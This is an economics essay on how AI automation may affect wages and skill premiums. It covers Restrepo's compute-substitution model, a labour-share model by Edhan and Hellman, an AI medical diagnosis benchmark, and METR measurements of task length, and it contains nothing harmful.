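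A direct test would give people and successive AI models the same difficult conversations and compare the results. If Wong is right, AI should remain useless at them however much computing it has. Researchers could compare outcomes, such as whether patients took their medicine or students passed the next exam. Wong expects standard tests to miss these tasks because an outsider can't specify the right answer in advance, but recording outcomes doesn't require a right answer.

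### When computing can do all essential work

Pascual Restrepo, who developed much of the task framework with Acemoglu, starts from the opposite premise. In the model of Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, the quantity produced of task $x$ is

$$y(x) = \ell(x) + \frac{q(x)}{\kappa(x)},$$

where $\ell(x)$ is human work, $q(x)$ is the computing power devoted to the task and $\kappa(x)$ is the computing it takes to replace one unit of human work. Restrepo assumes that $\kappa(x)$ eventually becomes finite for every task and that total computing power $Q$ grows without limit.

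The results depend on which tasks are bottlenecks. A task is a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing unless people or machines do more of it, or if its value rises without limit. Restrepo suggests energy production and logistics as examples. Other work, which might include hospitality and crafts, is supplementary, meaning the economy can grow without more of it. If only people did a bottleneck task, its price would keep rising until it was worth using computing power to do it. Machines therefore end up doing at least part of every bottleneck task, though people may work alongside them.

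If every task is a bottleneck, output in the long run is

$$Y = A\left(Q + \sum_s \kappa_s\,n_s\right),$$

where $n_s$ is the amount of skill $s$ that people supply, $\kappa_s$ is the computing needed to replace a unit of it in the most demanding task it can do, and $A$ is what one unit of computing adds to output. People and computers now simply add up. The wage of skill $s$ is $A\kappa_s$, the value of the computing that a worker saves. Where people keep some supplementary work to themselves, they earn less than this, since otherwise firms would automate it.

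A skill can still earn a premium in such an economy. If a unit of computing adds 2 dollars to output, and replacing an hour of judgement takes 15 units while replacing an hour of routine work takes 5, an hour of judgement earns 30 dollars and an hour of routine work earns 10. The premium now depends on how much more computing it takes to imitate judgement, and no longer on how much AI helps people exercise it. It stays at 20 dollars while the rest of the economy grows, but an algorithm that imitated judgement with 5 units would remove it.

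Restrepo's equation leaves out amplification, which could raise this wage ceiling. If a tool that used little computing let someone do twice as much in an hour, their work would save twice as much computing and they could earn twice the wage. In the opening example, the ceiling still fell every year because the machine's cost kept halving. Restrepo's ceiling instead settles above zero, because algorithms stop improving and computing remains valuable when it can do all essential work.

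In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income falls towards zero, but total wages do not fall below their level before AI. To show this, Restrepo imagines a small cross-section of the workforce moving to a zone without AI, where they could produce as much as they did before. If the economy already uses everyone as productively as possible, these workers must add at least that much by staying. The argument applies only to total wages, so wages for particular skills could still fall a lot. It is also weaker if the zone would have to compete with AI for land or energy.

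The long run could be far off. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about $10^{21}$ operations a second and a human brain's at $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$. At the lower figure, eight billion brains have 80,000 times the computing capacity that exists now. If AI needed as much computing as a brain and capacity doubled every year, computers would take about 16 years to match the human total. More efficient algorithms would shorten that time.

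How long a premium lasts also depends on whether computing power or algorithms limit automation. If computing power is the constraint, AI takes over a worker's tasks one at a time, and wages change gradually. If algorithms are the constraint, a skill that AI can't yet imitate may earn a large premium because it is a bottleneck for everything else. The wage then drops at once when an algorithm can do the last of the skill's tasks. In that case, a rising premium could mean that firms have a strong reason to automate the skill.

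Restrepo and Wong both expect computing to take over most work, but they reach opposite conclusions about who gets the income. In Wong's model, nearly all of it eventually goes to people, and growth stops because their work is the bottleneck. In Restrepo's, nearly all of it goes to the owners of computing, and growth continues. The difference comes solely from Wong's assumption that some essential tasks stay human permanently, which amounts to making $\kappa$ infinite for them. Restrepo answers by imagining an AI therapist that performs like the best human ones, knows the patient perfectly and is always available, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a person. On this view, enough computing makes up for any missing human touch. Some people might well insist, because they want to talk to someone who has suffered too. Their preference could preserve human work without Wong's premise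 about data, but only if they kept to it despite a large difference in price.

Even where some human work survives, the number of people doing it can shrink. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, include both amplification and automation by combining human labour $L$ and artificial labour $\Lambda$ into

$$M = \left[(1-\beta)\,a^{\theta}L^{\rho} + \beta\Lambda^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}.$$

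Near full automation, a rise in the share of tasks done by machines reduces total labour income and the number of human jobs in the same proportion, so average pay per job stays the same. Amplifying people in the remaining tasks can then raise that average. If the human share of tasks fell from 10 percent to 1 percent while amplification doubled the pay for each remaining job, nine jobs in ten would disappear and total labour income would fall by 80 percent, but a wage survey of people still in work would show that pay had doubled.

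### Diagnosis, research and long software tasks

Espinal Maya counts judgement in context among the skills that AI amplifies, and medical diagnosis is a clear example of such judgement. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports a test in which an AI system and generalist physicians diagnosed simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83 percent of the time and physicians with reference materials 36 percent. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

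The AI did this without a physician, so the result concerns replacement. Amplification would require a physician with the AI to do better than the AI alone, and the figures suggest limited room for that. Out of 100 hard cases, the AI gets 17 wrong. If physicians solved those at the same rate as the others, they would get about 6 right, and a physician who knew exactly when to overrule the AI would raise the total to 89 percent. On the same assumption, the AI would be right and the physician wrong in 53 cases, so a physician who overruled the AI too often would make the results worse.

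Specialists usually handle cases this hard, and they might add more. The simulation also did not establish what would happen to patients, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Still, the result moves at least one kind of judgement, diagnosing disease from questions and test results, towards the skills that AI replaces. This is consistent with Wong, who would class such reasoning as distributional and expect people to keep the job of telling patients their diagnosis.

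Research gives more support to the original list. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes how the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent against that standard, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

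These are failures of strategic reasoning and creative synthesis, two skills that Espinal Maya also lists as amplified. A researcher who can choose a good question and recognise a weak answer can still add to what the models do. But the test measured AI working alone, so it shows that people keep an advantage, not that AI helps them use it better. The advantage may not last long. A month before, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, had reported an average of 65 percent for the two leading models of the time, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

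Mollick (2026) comes to a similar view in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, after using the newer Claude model. Mollick finds that AI almost matches most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, and that its remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. Mollick excludes work with other people from this comparison. If both observations hold, the division between amplified and replaced skills is shifting from judgement versus routine towards work with people versus work on a computer.

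METR, which ran the programming trials, measures the length of tasks that AI can complete. Its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, estimates that public models can complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, succeeding half the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and METR finds that it now doubles about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software. Work of this length usually requires planning and changes of approach, so it is doubtful that AI will permanently amplify the ability to plan.

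People are still useful when AI succeeds at a task only half the time. Suppose a task would take someone 27 hours, but they can check the AI's work in 3 hours and always spot a failure. The AI needs two attempts on average, so the person spends 6 hours checking and is 4.5 times as productive. If AI succeeded 90 percent of the time, the multiplier would be about 8. It can never exceed 9, because the person spends at least 3 hours checking. Once AI is reliable enough, the firm can save more only by dropping the check, and AI then automates the task instead of amplifying the person's skill.
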